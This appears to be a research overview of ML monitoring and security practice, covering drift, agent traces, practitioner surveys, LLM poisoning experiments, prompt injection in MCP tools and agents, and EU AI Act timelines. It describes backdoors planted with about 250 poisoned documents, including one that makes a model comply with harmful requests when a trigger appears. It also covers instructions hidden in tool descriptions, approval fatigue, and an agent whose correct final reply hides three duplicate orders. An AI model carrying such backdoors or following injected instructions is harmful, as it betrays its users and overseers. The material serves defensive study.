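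Retraining is the right response to a lasting change in the world, but it can make a data fault worse. Suppose healthy pumps vibrate at about 2 millimetres per second and failing ones at 6. The contractor switches to inches by mistake, and the readings become 0.08 and 0.24. The drift monitor raises an alert, which automatically starts retraining on the latest three months of data. The new model learns to flag readings above about 0.15, and it performs well until the contractor corrects the units. Readings from healthy pumps then return to 2, and the model flags every pump in the city.

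The monitor would not have warned anyone in the meantime. Teams commonly update the drift baseline when they retrain, so the faulty readings became the new baseline and the index fell back to around zero. Keeping the old baseline alongside the new one would have left the change visible.

A successful model can also spoil its own future training data. Suppose 100 pumps have high vibration and 60 of them would fail without repair. Crews act on the model's warnings and repair 90 of the 100 at random, so only about six pumps fail. If the engineers record the other 94 as healthy, the apparent failure rate of pumps with high vibration drops from 60% to 6%, and the retrained model will predict a fairly low risk for such pumps. The engineers should mark a repaired pump's outcome as unknown unless an inspection showed whether it was about to fail.

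| Cause of the problem | Restoring the old model | Retraining on recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty new model | Helps | May hide the original mistake |
| Supplier changed the units | Does not help | Seems to help until the units change back |
| Broken sensor | Does not help | Cannot recover the missing information |
| New bearings that fail at lower vibration | Does not help | Helps once there are enough recorded failures |
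| Wrong business rule after the model | Does not help | Does not help |

The best response depends on the cause, which teams often don't know when the alert arrives. Naveed and colleagues found that most automatic responses either block unacceptable output or retrain the model, and that both usually follow a preset trigger instead of a diagnosis. A safer routine is to check the recent data first, train the new model without replacing the old one, and compare both on verified cases from before and after the change. Neither Abdelkader's survey nor the survey of 91 practitioners reports how often retraining has made a fault worse.

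### How much evidence is there that monitoring works?

The review by Naveed and colleagues shows how little evidence there is for the available monitoring tools. Of its 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Most of those 45 are vendors' websites. Some cite figures such as thousands of customer teams or billions of monitored predictions, which show how widely companies use a product but not whether it catches faults.

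Tests on stored data usually measure whether a monitor detects known faults, but leave out the delays, false alarms and unclear responsibilities that practitioners complain about. A monitor can detect 95% of faults in such a test and still be useless if it sends 50 alerts a day. None of the 94 sources covers the whole system from data preparation to business results, which may partly explain why causes are hard to find.

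The review includes Abdelkader's survey among its sources, and Hira Naveed led both the review and the survey of 91 practitioners. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker support than agreement between independent teams would be.

In that survey, 77% of respondents said they monitored their ML systems. It also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in production had no monitoring. Practice may have improved, but the questions also differ. Someone who monitors only one of ten models can truthfully answer yes in the later survey.

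About three quarters of the respondents who monitored their systems had encountered problems in live use, compared with about half of those who did not. Monitoring itself is unlikely to cause problems. Teams with difficult systems may be more likely to monitor them, and teams without monitoring probably miss some failures. A company's report of no problems is therefore more reassuring if the company also explains how it would have detected them.

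### What changes with language models and agents

Judging a language model's answer is harder than telling whether a pump has failed, because the answer can be partly right, correct but irrelevant, or fluent and false. Participants in the 2025 survey said they often monitored generative AI systems by hand because suitable tools were hard to find. Many more tools now exist, and 50 of the 94 sources in the 2026 review cover generative AI, though 33 of those 50 are tool websites.

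Many tools use a second language model as a judge to score answers for accuracy, relevance or safety. This lets teams check far more answers than people could read. However, a judge's scores are also a proxy, and researchers have done little to test how well they agree with experts across different models and subjects. A team can check the judge by having people rate a random sample of the same answers and comparing the scores, and can repeat this whenever the judge or the model changes.

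If the system looks up documents before answering, the team has to monitor the search separately from the answers. An assistant that gives the wrong bearing size may have found the wrong manual or misread the right one, and an engineer who has only the final answer can't tell which.

Agents need even closer monitoring because they take several steps and use other software. Suppose the water company's assistant gets a request for a new bearing. The ordering system is slow to respond, so the assistant tries three times and buys three bearings. It then replies that a bearing will arrive on Thursday, which is correct, so a monitor that checks only the final reply would miss the mistake. To find it, the company needs a trace, which is a record of each step with the tool the agent used, the instructions it gave and the result. A trace can also show that the agent followed a prompt injection hidden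 in a manual.

Traces are long, and people can read only a few. If one run in 1,000 contains a serious mistake and a reviewer reads 100 random traces a day, the reviewer has less than a 10% chance of finding one on a given day. Automatic rules can check every run for specific signs of trouble, such as repeated orders, unusually high costs or access to a file the task did not require. But they miss mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for.

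The US standards institute NIST collected practitioners' views on these problems at three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the discussions with a review of 87 papers. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do when a monitor found something unusual. They also had little insight into how outside applications used their data, and some found it hard to keep up with vendors' frequent releases. A model that a company uses over the internet may start behaving differently even though the company has changed nothing.

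Detailed logs can expose customers' private information. Rao and colleagues report that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing activity logs. Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's actions may identify the person who used it.

Rollback is also less useful for agents, because restoring yesterday's version of the assistant does not cancel the orders for the two extra bearings. Actions that are expensive or hard to undo need a check beforehand, such as a spending limit in the ordering system or a person who approves each order. The ordering system could also give each request a unique number and refuse to process the same number twice, which would have prevented the duplicate orders without monitoring the model.

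## Which attacks do practitioners report?

When a model's predictions get worse, monitoring rarely shows whether someone caused the change on purpose, so researchers studying attacks have asked the people who run ML systems. The answers depend on whether researchers ask about attacks practitioners fear or attacks they have experienced, and on whether they count ordinary breaches, such as the theft of customer records from a database, along with attacks on the model.

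The most detailed interviews and surveys date from 2020 to 2023, before agents built on language models became common in companies. Newer evidence comes mainly from security tests and individual incidents.

### What practitioners feared around 2020

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on ML systems for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though in small organisations one person sometimes held both roles. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. The sample included no start-ups.

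The interviewers went through a list of 11 attacks with each organisation and asked which would affect it most. Ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, also called model extraction. Four chose backdoors, and four chose model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a finished model. Three chose membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and two chose evasion. These add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so one may have given two answers. None chose an attack through the ML supply chain, although tampered model files have since become a documented problem.

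Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users provoked into offensive posts in 2016. One financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its worry about inappropriate recommendations. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had working knowledge of attacks on ML, so many were probably choosing from a list of attacks they had only just heard of. The organisations worried more about ordinary attacks. A security analyst said the main threat was "spearphishing and malware on the box" (fraudulent messages aimed at particular employees and malicious software on their computers) and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

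In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees, for 40 minutes on average. Two multinational companies had declined to take part after assessing the risk. Participants drew the pipeline of one of their own projects and explained where threats could arise. The interviewers then asked how some example attacks would work in that project.

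Participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study often confused attacks on models with ordinary security threats. Some began a sentence about evasion and ended it with cryptographic keys. They also thought about whole workflows with several components, while most academic papers study a single model. More than a third felt insecure about attacks on ML, and the study found evidence that some companies had faced semi-automated fraud against their systems. If practitioners do not separate attacks on models from other attacks in conversation, they are unlikely to do so in a questionnaire, and answers to a single question like "has anyone attacked your AI?" will include both.

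### What practitioners had experienced

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* by asking for descriptions. They surveyed 139 practitioners found through their own contacts and online communities. Of these, 24 (17%) said that someone or something had circumvented one of their AI-based systems or workflows.

| What the 24 respondents described | Number |
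|---|---|
| Attack on a model (three evasion, two poisoning) | 5 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to a model | 6 |
| Ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Some of the five attacks on models are doubtful too. In two of the three evasion cases, respondents reported that image recognition errors had led self-driving cars to plan dangerous paths, but they did not think anyone had caused the errors intentionally. In the third, job seekers had tailored their applications to an automated system. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. The other described employees of a partner company who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, so they either delayed or sabotaged the work. Their job gave them the access they needed, and they did not need technical skill.

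Excluding the two car cases, three of the 139 respondents (2%) described an attack on a model. If all nine unclear answers also concerned attacks on models, the share would be about 9%. Accidental faults can also look like attacks. One respondent described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a badly configured filter caused one very common family of malware to skew the training data, making a new model worse than the old one.

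Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents which security challenges concerned them most, before mentioning any specific attack. The answers included 52 mentions of data (such as leaks and the handling of sensitive records), 35 of ordinary security and only 21 of attacks on ML. Seven answers named poisoning, three named evasion and one named model stealing. About half the respondents thought an attack in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it was likely or very likely.

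Respondents then read short descriptions of attacks and judged how relevant each was to them. Those who worried about membership inference mostly feared a data breach. Poisoning was mostly dismissed by respondents who believed outsiders could not reach their training data, but keeping outsiders out would not have protected the company with the resentful labellers.

One of the described attacks, altering training data to delete a model that had not yet been trained, was invented and made no sense. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. In this sample, people who already knew about attacks on ML were more worried about them, but having experienced a circumvention was not associated with greater worry.

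In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined published and newly collected reports into a database of 32 incidents. Many happened because companies had not followed established security and privacy practices. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access control might have helped against direct attacks on AI, but they found little research on best practices. The database helps explain how incidents happen but cannot show how often, because nobody knows how many systems the 32 incidents came from.

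### How much access attackers have

Academic papers on attacks start from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares these assumptions with real systems for the six most studied attacks. The study surveyed 271 practitioners from April to July 2023, and 201 of them completed the questionnaire. The questions were about which parts of a system outsiders could reach, so respondents could answer without knowing anything about attacks.

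| Attack | What the attacker usually needs | Respondents whose systems give outsiders that access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and live inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | Model and live inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without access to the model | Live inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Live inputs and the model's outputs | 35.3% |
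| Membership inference | Live inputs and the model's outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (deducing properties of the training data) | Model weights | 4.8% |

All six attacks were possible for at least part of the sample, but research often assumed that attackers had too much access. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 had the attacker change 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three had the attacker change even more. To estimate how much an outsider could change in practice, Grosse and colleagues asked how much training data came from public sources, where anyone might tamper with it. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and another 20% used less than a tenth. At most 11% were in the 10% to 30% range that most papers studied.

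Research on model stealing had a similar mismatch with practice. Of 40 papers, 25 required between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries (37%), fewer than 100 (16%) or an unlimited number (16%). An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no limit, so the gap is narrower than these figures suggest, and about 24% of respondents' systems would be open to such an attack.

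An attacker can also poison a model without direct access to its training data, by altering a public website before a company collects data from it or by tampering with a pre-trained model that the company later adapts. Nearly half of the respondents (48%) fine-tuned models made by others.

Access is necessary for an attack but not sufficient, so the percentages in the table are not shares of vulnerable systems. A company that accepts unlimited queries may have good defences, and one that reports no outside access may have an opening that nobody there knows about. Most respondents were in Europe or North America. The survey also asked respondents to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. Many probably had no idea, since the answers clustered so evenly around 50 that Grosse and colleagues could not use them.

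### How much data a poisoner needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. If an attacker had to poison a tenth of the data, large language models would be nearly impossible to attack this way, because a tenth of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models also trained on more text, up to about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

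The researchers tried to plant a simple backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

A poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. An earlier study assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

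For backdoors in language models, counting poisoned documents now looks more sensible than assuming a percentage of the training data. A backdoor concerns only a trigger that hardly ever appears in clean text, so extra clean text probably does little to weaken it. Some of the research that assumed larger shares is still consistent with this result, because it studied ordinary poisoning, which tries to make a model worse in general and whose false examples therefore compete with correct ones.

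Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of a large image dataset by buying expired web domains. In a dataset of 400 million images, that share is 40,000 images, so the tiny percentage is no reason to dismiss the threat. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 poisoned documents does not carry over to images, because they tested only language models.

Companies that adapt existing models have the same problem on a smaller scale. In further experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a prompt contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A company therefore cannot rely on clean data to dilute poisoned data.

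Spot checks would not help much either. If 250 of a training set's 260 million documents were poisoned, reviewers who read 100,000 at random would have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one. Automatic filters can examine every document, but their designers need some idea of what to look for.

The experiments do not show that anyone can plant a harmful backdoor in a current commercial model. Making a model write gibberish is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviour would need more documents. Their largest model is small compared with commercial ones. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

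The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic, in its own account of the study, considers this the main obstacle and argues that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make that page longer. The survey of 271 practitioners shows that few companies let outsiders touch their training data, but according to the poisoning experiments, an attacker who does gain access may not need to change much.

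### Prompt injection in assistants and agents

Anyone who can get text into the input of a system built on a language model can attempt prompt injection, even without access to the training data or the model. The surveys described so far had no questions about this attack, and Grosse and colleagues excluded people who only used tools such as ChatGPT from their 2023 survey. More recent surveys of practitioners, such as the one by Abdelkader and colleagues, add little because they cover attacks as one problem among many.

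In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested the security of seven programming assistants and similar tools that connect a language model to other software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The model reads a description of each connected tool to decide how to use it, and an attacker can hide instructions in that description. A connected tool can also behave well until the user approves it, then change.

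The seven products' safeguards differed widely. Claude Desktop's were strong, while the code editor Cursor often let hidden instructions through. Developers update these products frequently, so these results may already be out of date. A more lasting weakness is that several products rely on the user to approve risky actions. Huang and colleagues warn that users who see many requests get tired and approve them in bulk, including the malicious one.

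Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four teams of researchers broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets ranged from a browser assistant to the memory that an agent keeps between tasks. The teams demonstrated that these attacks are possible, but their work doesn't show that criminals have used them.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This suggests that they intend to carry out such attacks, but doesn't show that anyone has been harmed. As evidence of real incidents, Huang and colleagues cite Microsoft's security response team, which describes indirect prompt injection as one of the most prevalent techniques.

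According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud provider sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud used the prompts to combat abuse of its services, and in December 2026 it said it would stop. The company was trying to protect itself, but an agent's owner could see this as an attack, since an outsider was trying to make the agent hand over private information.

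No complete defence exists yet. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) writes that an AI system's behaviour cannot be trusted once the system reads anything from a third party. According to the draft, the best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. At the water company, the assistant that reads suppliers' manuals could then recommend a spare part but not order it.

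### Breaches around the model and attacks carried out with AI

Many incidents reported in the news as AI attacks do not target the model. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. The prompts contained unique web addresses and fake login details that nobody had a legitimate reason to use, but outsiders opened the addresses and tried the logins. Dragos found evidence of break-ins at AI providers, of marketplaces for AI services that read customers' prompts without permission, and of careless data handling.

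Getting these secrets did not require tricking a model, but the damage to a company that pastes passwords or customer records into prompts could be as serious as that from a successful prompt injection. The experiment's planted secrets can also reveal breaches that surveys may miss because the affected company has not noticed them or does not want to admit them.

In other cases, the attacker uses AI and the victim may have no ML system. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, reports that Spain's data protection agency announced the country's first data breach carried out with an AI agent. The breach is evidence about attackers' abilities, but not about the weaknesses of ML systems. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face belongs to both categories, because AI agents carried it out and got in through a malicious dataset.

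A company that combines these categories will draw the wrong lessons. Faster software updates help against an AI agent that searches a network for known security holes, but they do nothing about an AI assistant that follows a malicious instruction in a supplier's manual.

### Why nobody knows the true rate

*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) compares nine collections of AI incidents as of June 2025. Most of them combine attacks on AI systems with ethical problems, ordinary breaches or attacks carried out with AI. The largest, run by the OECD, had more than 4,500 entries, and the smallest had 31. Five rely on public material such as news reports and research papers, and only the collection of 32 incidents by Grosse and colleagues includes anonymous reports from companies. A growing number of entries may therefore reflect more attacks, more press coverage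 or a broader definition.

Existing schemes for reporting AI incidents and software vulnerabilities do not suit attacks on machine-learning systems well. A draft standard for AI incidents is built on 29 data fields, such as who was harmed, but none covers the attacker. The system for software vulnerabilities deals mainly with flaws in software that other people can inspect. But a weakness in one model may also affect many others, and if the company that owns the model refuses to share it or its training data, outsiders can't check the report.

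The group behind *Mind the Gap* therefore developed a taxonomy for AI security incidents, based on suggestions from practitioners. It has three parts:

- **The vulnerability.** The reporter describes the model, its intended use, the type of attack, and where the data, weights and code came from.
- **The incident.** This part records the stage of the lifecycle, who had access to what, which defences were in place, and what the attacker intended.
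- **The consequences.** The reporter notes the harm, any breach of regulations, and whether the same attack could affect other systems.

Such a report on the sabotaged labels in the survey of 139 practitioners would have recorded that the labellers worked for a partner company, what they could change, and whether anyone checked their work. Other companies could have learned from those details, but the survey answer was one sentence long.

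To test the taxonomy, three of the researchers independently applied it to five known incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number either of them used. Agreement among the researchers averaged 0.71, which they consider good, but their agreement with ChatGPT was only about 0.55. The researchers disagreed with each other most about the type of harm and about whether an attack would work on other systems.

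Some practitioners found the taxonomy bureaucratic, because reporters are asked for information they may not know or want to share outside the company. The taxonomy does not yet cover AI agents, so it leaves out many of the prompt injection cases from 2026. It also requires malicious intent, which would be hard to establish for the self-driving cars and open to dispute for Alibaba Cloud.

Even a perfect form records only what people notice and decide to report. Suppose attackers target the models of 20% of companies, half of those companies notice that something is wrong, half of those recognise an attack, and half of those tell a researcher. The survey rate would then be 2.5%, an eighth of the true rate. Under the same assumptions, the five reports among 139 practitioners (3.6%) would correspond to a true rate of 29%. But if some of the five were honest mistakes, as two of the respondents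 suspected, the figure could also be too high.

Published cases probably overrepresent attacks that are interesting to write about and underrepresent those that worked quietly. Researchers publish their successful demonstrations, but *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a review of attacks on programming tools, points out that skilled attackers may succeed without anyone disclosing it.

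## Why do known weaknesses go unrepaired?

Many teams do not fix the weaknesses they find. In *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) asked 34 AI practitioners what happened after they found a problem with a system's security, privacy, fairness or transparency. Seventeen said they had not fixed it, 12 said their team had dealt with it, and five said a third party had.

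Twelve people then said what had stopped them, and each could give several reasons. Seven said the repair would have taken too long, six that it would probably have made the system perform worse, five that it needed more staff effort than they could spare, and four that it cost too much. None said that nobody knew how to fix the problem. However, the researchers had looked for people who already knew something about trustworthy AI, so not knowing how may well be a more common reason elsewhere. The answers do not show how many of the 17 unfixed problems concerned security.

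An older survey suggests that teams especially neglected security. In *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2021) asked ML teams how far they followed 14 recommended practices, and 42 of the 103 responses were usable. "Assure application security" had the lowest adoption. It covered both model robustness and ordinary measures such as penetration testing, where hired testers try to break in, so we cannot tell which of the two the teams lacked. Serban and colleagues suspect that teams saw little point in the available defences, because attackers had got past all those published against adversarial examples.

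### Three barriers to defending a model

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of why known weaknesses go unrepaired. It is based on interviews, lasting 80 minutes on average, with 21 data scientists and engineers recruited on the freelancing platform Upwork. The job advertisement did not mention security, so it did not mainly attract people interested in it. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of attacks on ML models, and only one had put a defence in place. The interviews predate the spread of AI agents in companies, but most of the obstacles reported in the paper have little to do with the type of model.

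The first barrier was that participants' projects, compliance courses and degrees rarely required them to learn about attacks on ML. Only one participant, who handled classified data for a defence contractor, recalled an assignment that involved such attacks. Company security courses taught people to recognise fraudulent emails and not to write passwords on sticky notes. Three participants had come across attacks on ML at university and could each name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had picked up the subject by chance from podcasts or social media. Research papers were the main detailed source, but several participants found them hard to follow or apply.

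The second barrier was that participants could not judge their own risk. Only one had tested a model for vulnerability to attack before release, and none monitored live models for attacks. One data scientist did offer colleagues a treat for breaking a model with any input they liked. This is a good way to find odd inputs that cause errors, but people typing by hand are unlikely to find the small, calculated changes an attacker's software would try.

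Some participants also misunderstood how attacks work. An attacker can develop an evasion attack by sending inputs to a model and observing its answers, but one engineer, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, believed that evasion required breaking into the company's internal systems. A manager in banking expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models. But clients could already query those models, and a dishonest client could use the answers to extract private data without breaking in.

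The third barrier was how companies divided and prioritised work. Data engineers did not know what the modellers would build, and modellers assumed data from a client or another department was safe. This makes backdoors hard to prevent, because the poisoned data enter during collection but the harm appears only in live use. The banking manager said the security team and the data scientists lived in "two different sets of worlds". When the interviewers asked who should protect the models, participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company, and only one participant knew of a team with that job.

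Teams also had to weigh defences against deadlines and budgets. The defence contractor's data scientist estimated that a company would need three or four specialists and spend millions of dollars a year. Another participant said a bank would not accept lower accuracy, because it would lose money, so the security staff would have to adapt.

Mink and colleagues did not try to measure how common each barrier was, and freelancers may have less contact with a company's security staff than permanent employees. But later studies of related problems had similar findings. In 2025, developers surveyed by Gao and colleagues rated staff shortages as one of their two greatest difficulties in checking pre-trained models, and Wang and Groth found legal and technical teams that each thought the other was in charge.

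None of the 21 participants knew of a ready-made tool for defending a model. Several said they would look for one in the software libraries and cloud services they already used. Teams don't need a specialist or a budget to benefit from a safe default in a popular library. For example, PyTorch's restricted loading of pickle files protects people who have never heard of malicious model files.

### Does training help?

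There is little evidence that teaching practitioners about attacks leads to repairs. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* reports that concern about attacks among 12 professionals was associated with a background in security but not with one in ML, though the paper's tables do not support this.

The participants rated how relevant security is to ML. Only one of the seven with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one. If the difference is real, it is the opposite of the one the paper suggests.

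The paper also reports the wrong probabilities from Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples. The test assumes no association and adds up the probabilities of the observed result and of all results that are no more likely. The paper reports only the probability of the observed result, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For education in security, the full test gives about 0.07 instead of the reported 0.035, so the result misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. For work experience in security, it gives 0.80 instead of 0.017. Education in ML, which the paper lists as unrelated to concern, also comes out at about 0.07, so the contrast between the two fields disappears. The researchers also ran six of these tests, so one could easily fall below 0.05 by chance.

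In a second study, the same team gave 15 students two 15-minute hacking exercises. Twelve solved the first, in which they trained a simple text classifier, and none solved the second, in which they had to poison a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more of them disagreed than before with the statement that ML and security are unrelated. The exercises may have changed some opinions, but the study did not test whether the students would build safer systems.

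Training probably works best if it covers defences as well as attacks and if the company gives someone time to use it. The practitioners studied by Baldassarre and colleagues had ideas about how to fix their problems, but half left the problems unfixed.

### The case against paying for robust models

Some companies may be right to leave the model itself undefended. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not try to make the model resistant to attack, at least not as a first step, because measures around the model usually reduce the risk at lower cost.

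One common way to make a model robust is to attack it repeatedly during training, so that it learns to handle altered inputs. Raff and colleagues write that this can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. The robust model is usually also less accurate on ordinary inputs, because it relies less on weak clues that are useful but easy to fake.

They then work out how much accuracy a company can afford to lose. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then break even when:

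loss of accuracy = accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. Out of 10,000 inputs, it fails on all 100 attacks and makes 495 errors on the other 9,900, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model that is 94.05% accurate on all inputs also makes 595 errors, so it is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If just one input in 10,000 is an attack, that limit falls to about 0.01 points. These figures leave out the extra cost of training, which makes the robust model even less attractive.

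The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues point out that an honest customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster moves the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth having even if its accuracy drops to about 86%.

The next premise is that few companies face attackers who are both able and willing to attack a model. Criminals tend to choose the easiest method. Someone who wants to falsify a diagnosis can more easily change the patient's record than manipulate a scan so that a model misreads it. An attacker who knows everything about a model has probably broken into the company already, and can do worse things there. Attackers with partial knowledge succeed less often. In one realistic test that Raff and colleagues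 cite, they succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

Finally, Raff and colleagues argue that cheaper safeguards are available:

- **Against poisoning**, a company can digitally sign each training record together with its label, which exposes later changes, and can return to an older copy of the data after an attack.
- **Against evasion**, it can require users to register, add rules written by people, replace the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and check a random sample of predictions by hand.
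- **Against the extraction of private data**, it can add a controlled amount of random noise to the model's answers, a method called differential privacy.

Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax system that used facial recognition to approve invoices. Criminals fooled it with stolen photos and faked video, and obtained $77 million. A more robust model might have helped, but the researchers recommend having people register in person and giving each a digital key to sign with.

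The random checks also help a company estimate how often it is attacked. If careful checks of 300 random predictions reveal no attack, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of inputs. A bank may need a much larger sample, because even much rarer attacks could be expensive.

### When cheaper safeguards fall short

The calculation requires a company to know how likely an attack is, and the interviews by Mink and colleagues show that this estimate can be badly wrong. The engineer who thought evasion required a break-in would have put the risk near zero, although any customer could have tried it. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 35% of respondents' systems gave outsiders enough access to attempt evasion without inside knowledge. The share of attacks can also rise quickly once one succeeds, because the attacker can repeat it or sell the method.

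Raff and colleagues also rated poisoning as unrealistic, partly because an attacker might have to change a lot of data. Souly and colleagues have since used only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models, which makes poisoning more plausible for companies that collect text from the web. Robust training, which teaches a model to withstand altered inputs, does not remove a backdoor, so companies still need to control where their data come from.

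Rules and registration work well if a company can say in advance what a valid input looks like and who may send it, but they work poorly for open-ended inputs such as street scenes. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, and the carmaker cannot make them register first. The car also has to act within a fraction of a second, so no one can review the prediction beforehand, and restoring an older model after a crash does not undo an injury. Here, a more robust model can be worth a considerable loss of accuracy. The carmaker would still need a second sensor or another backup, because some attacks can succeed even against robust models.

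Assistants built on language models also take open-ended inputs. Companies cannot buy a model that resists every prompt injection, so they have to limit what the assistant may do. For these assistants, Raff and colleagues seem to underestimate how common attacks are, but they seem right to look for protection outside the model.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many others build on, and recommend robust models for them. Some products also give attackers unlimited time to experiment. Researchers took apart the antivirus program Cylance and found text that made it trust a file, then got malicious files past the program by adding that text. Anyone could install the program at home, so registration would not have stopped this, and Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies. They also expect attacks on models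 to become more attractive as companies close the easier routes.

The water company's pump model receives readings only from the company's own sensors, so robust training would probably not be worth the effort. Signed records and saved copies of the data would help more, and the company should also make someone responsible for checking the repair contractor's reports against invoices.

### What EU law will require, and when

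Law can change these priorities. Of the 34 practitioners Baldassarre and colleagues questioned, 27 said they cared about trustworthy AI because they wanted to avoid breaking the law, while 19 cited keeping users or business. Serban and colleagues suspected that teams were more likely to explain decisions to users because the law on such explanations was more mature.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

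Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. Providers must manage how they collect, label and clean data, record where it came from, and look for gaps and harmful biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A provider that could not identify which contractor supplied half its records would have trouble meeting these requirements.

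Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance with backups, and must prevent biased outputs from feeding back into later training. They must also protect it against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses, including, where appropriate, with measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not prescribe robust training, so a provider could argue that safeguards around the model are enough for its particular risks.

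These duties do not apply yet. Most high-risk systems were due to come under them on 2 August 2026, and those in regulated products a year later. Shortly before the first date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

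| Type of high-risk system | Articles 10 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

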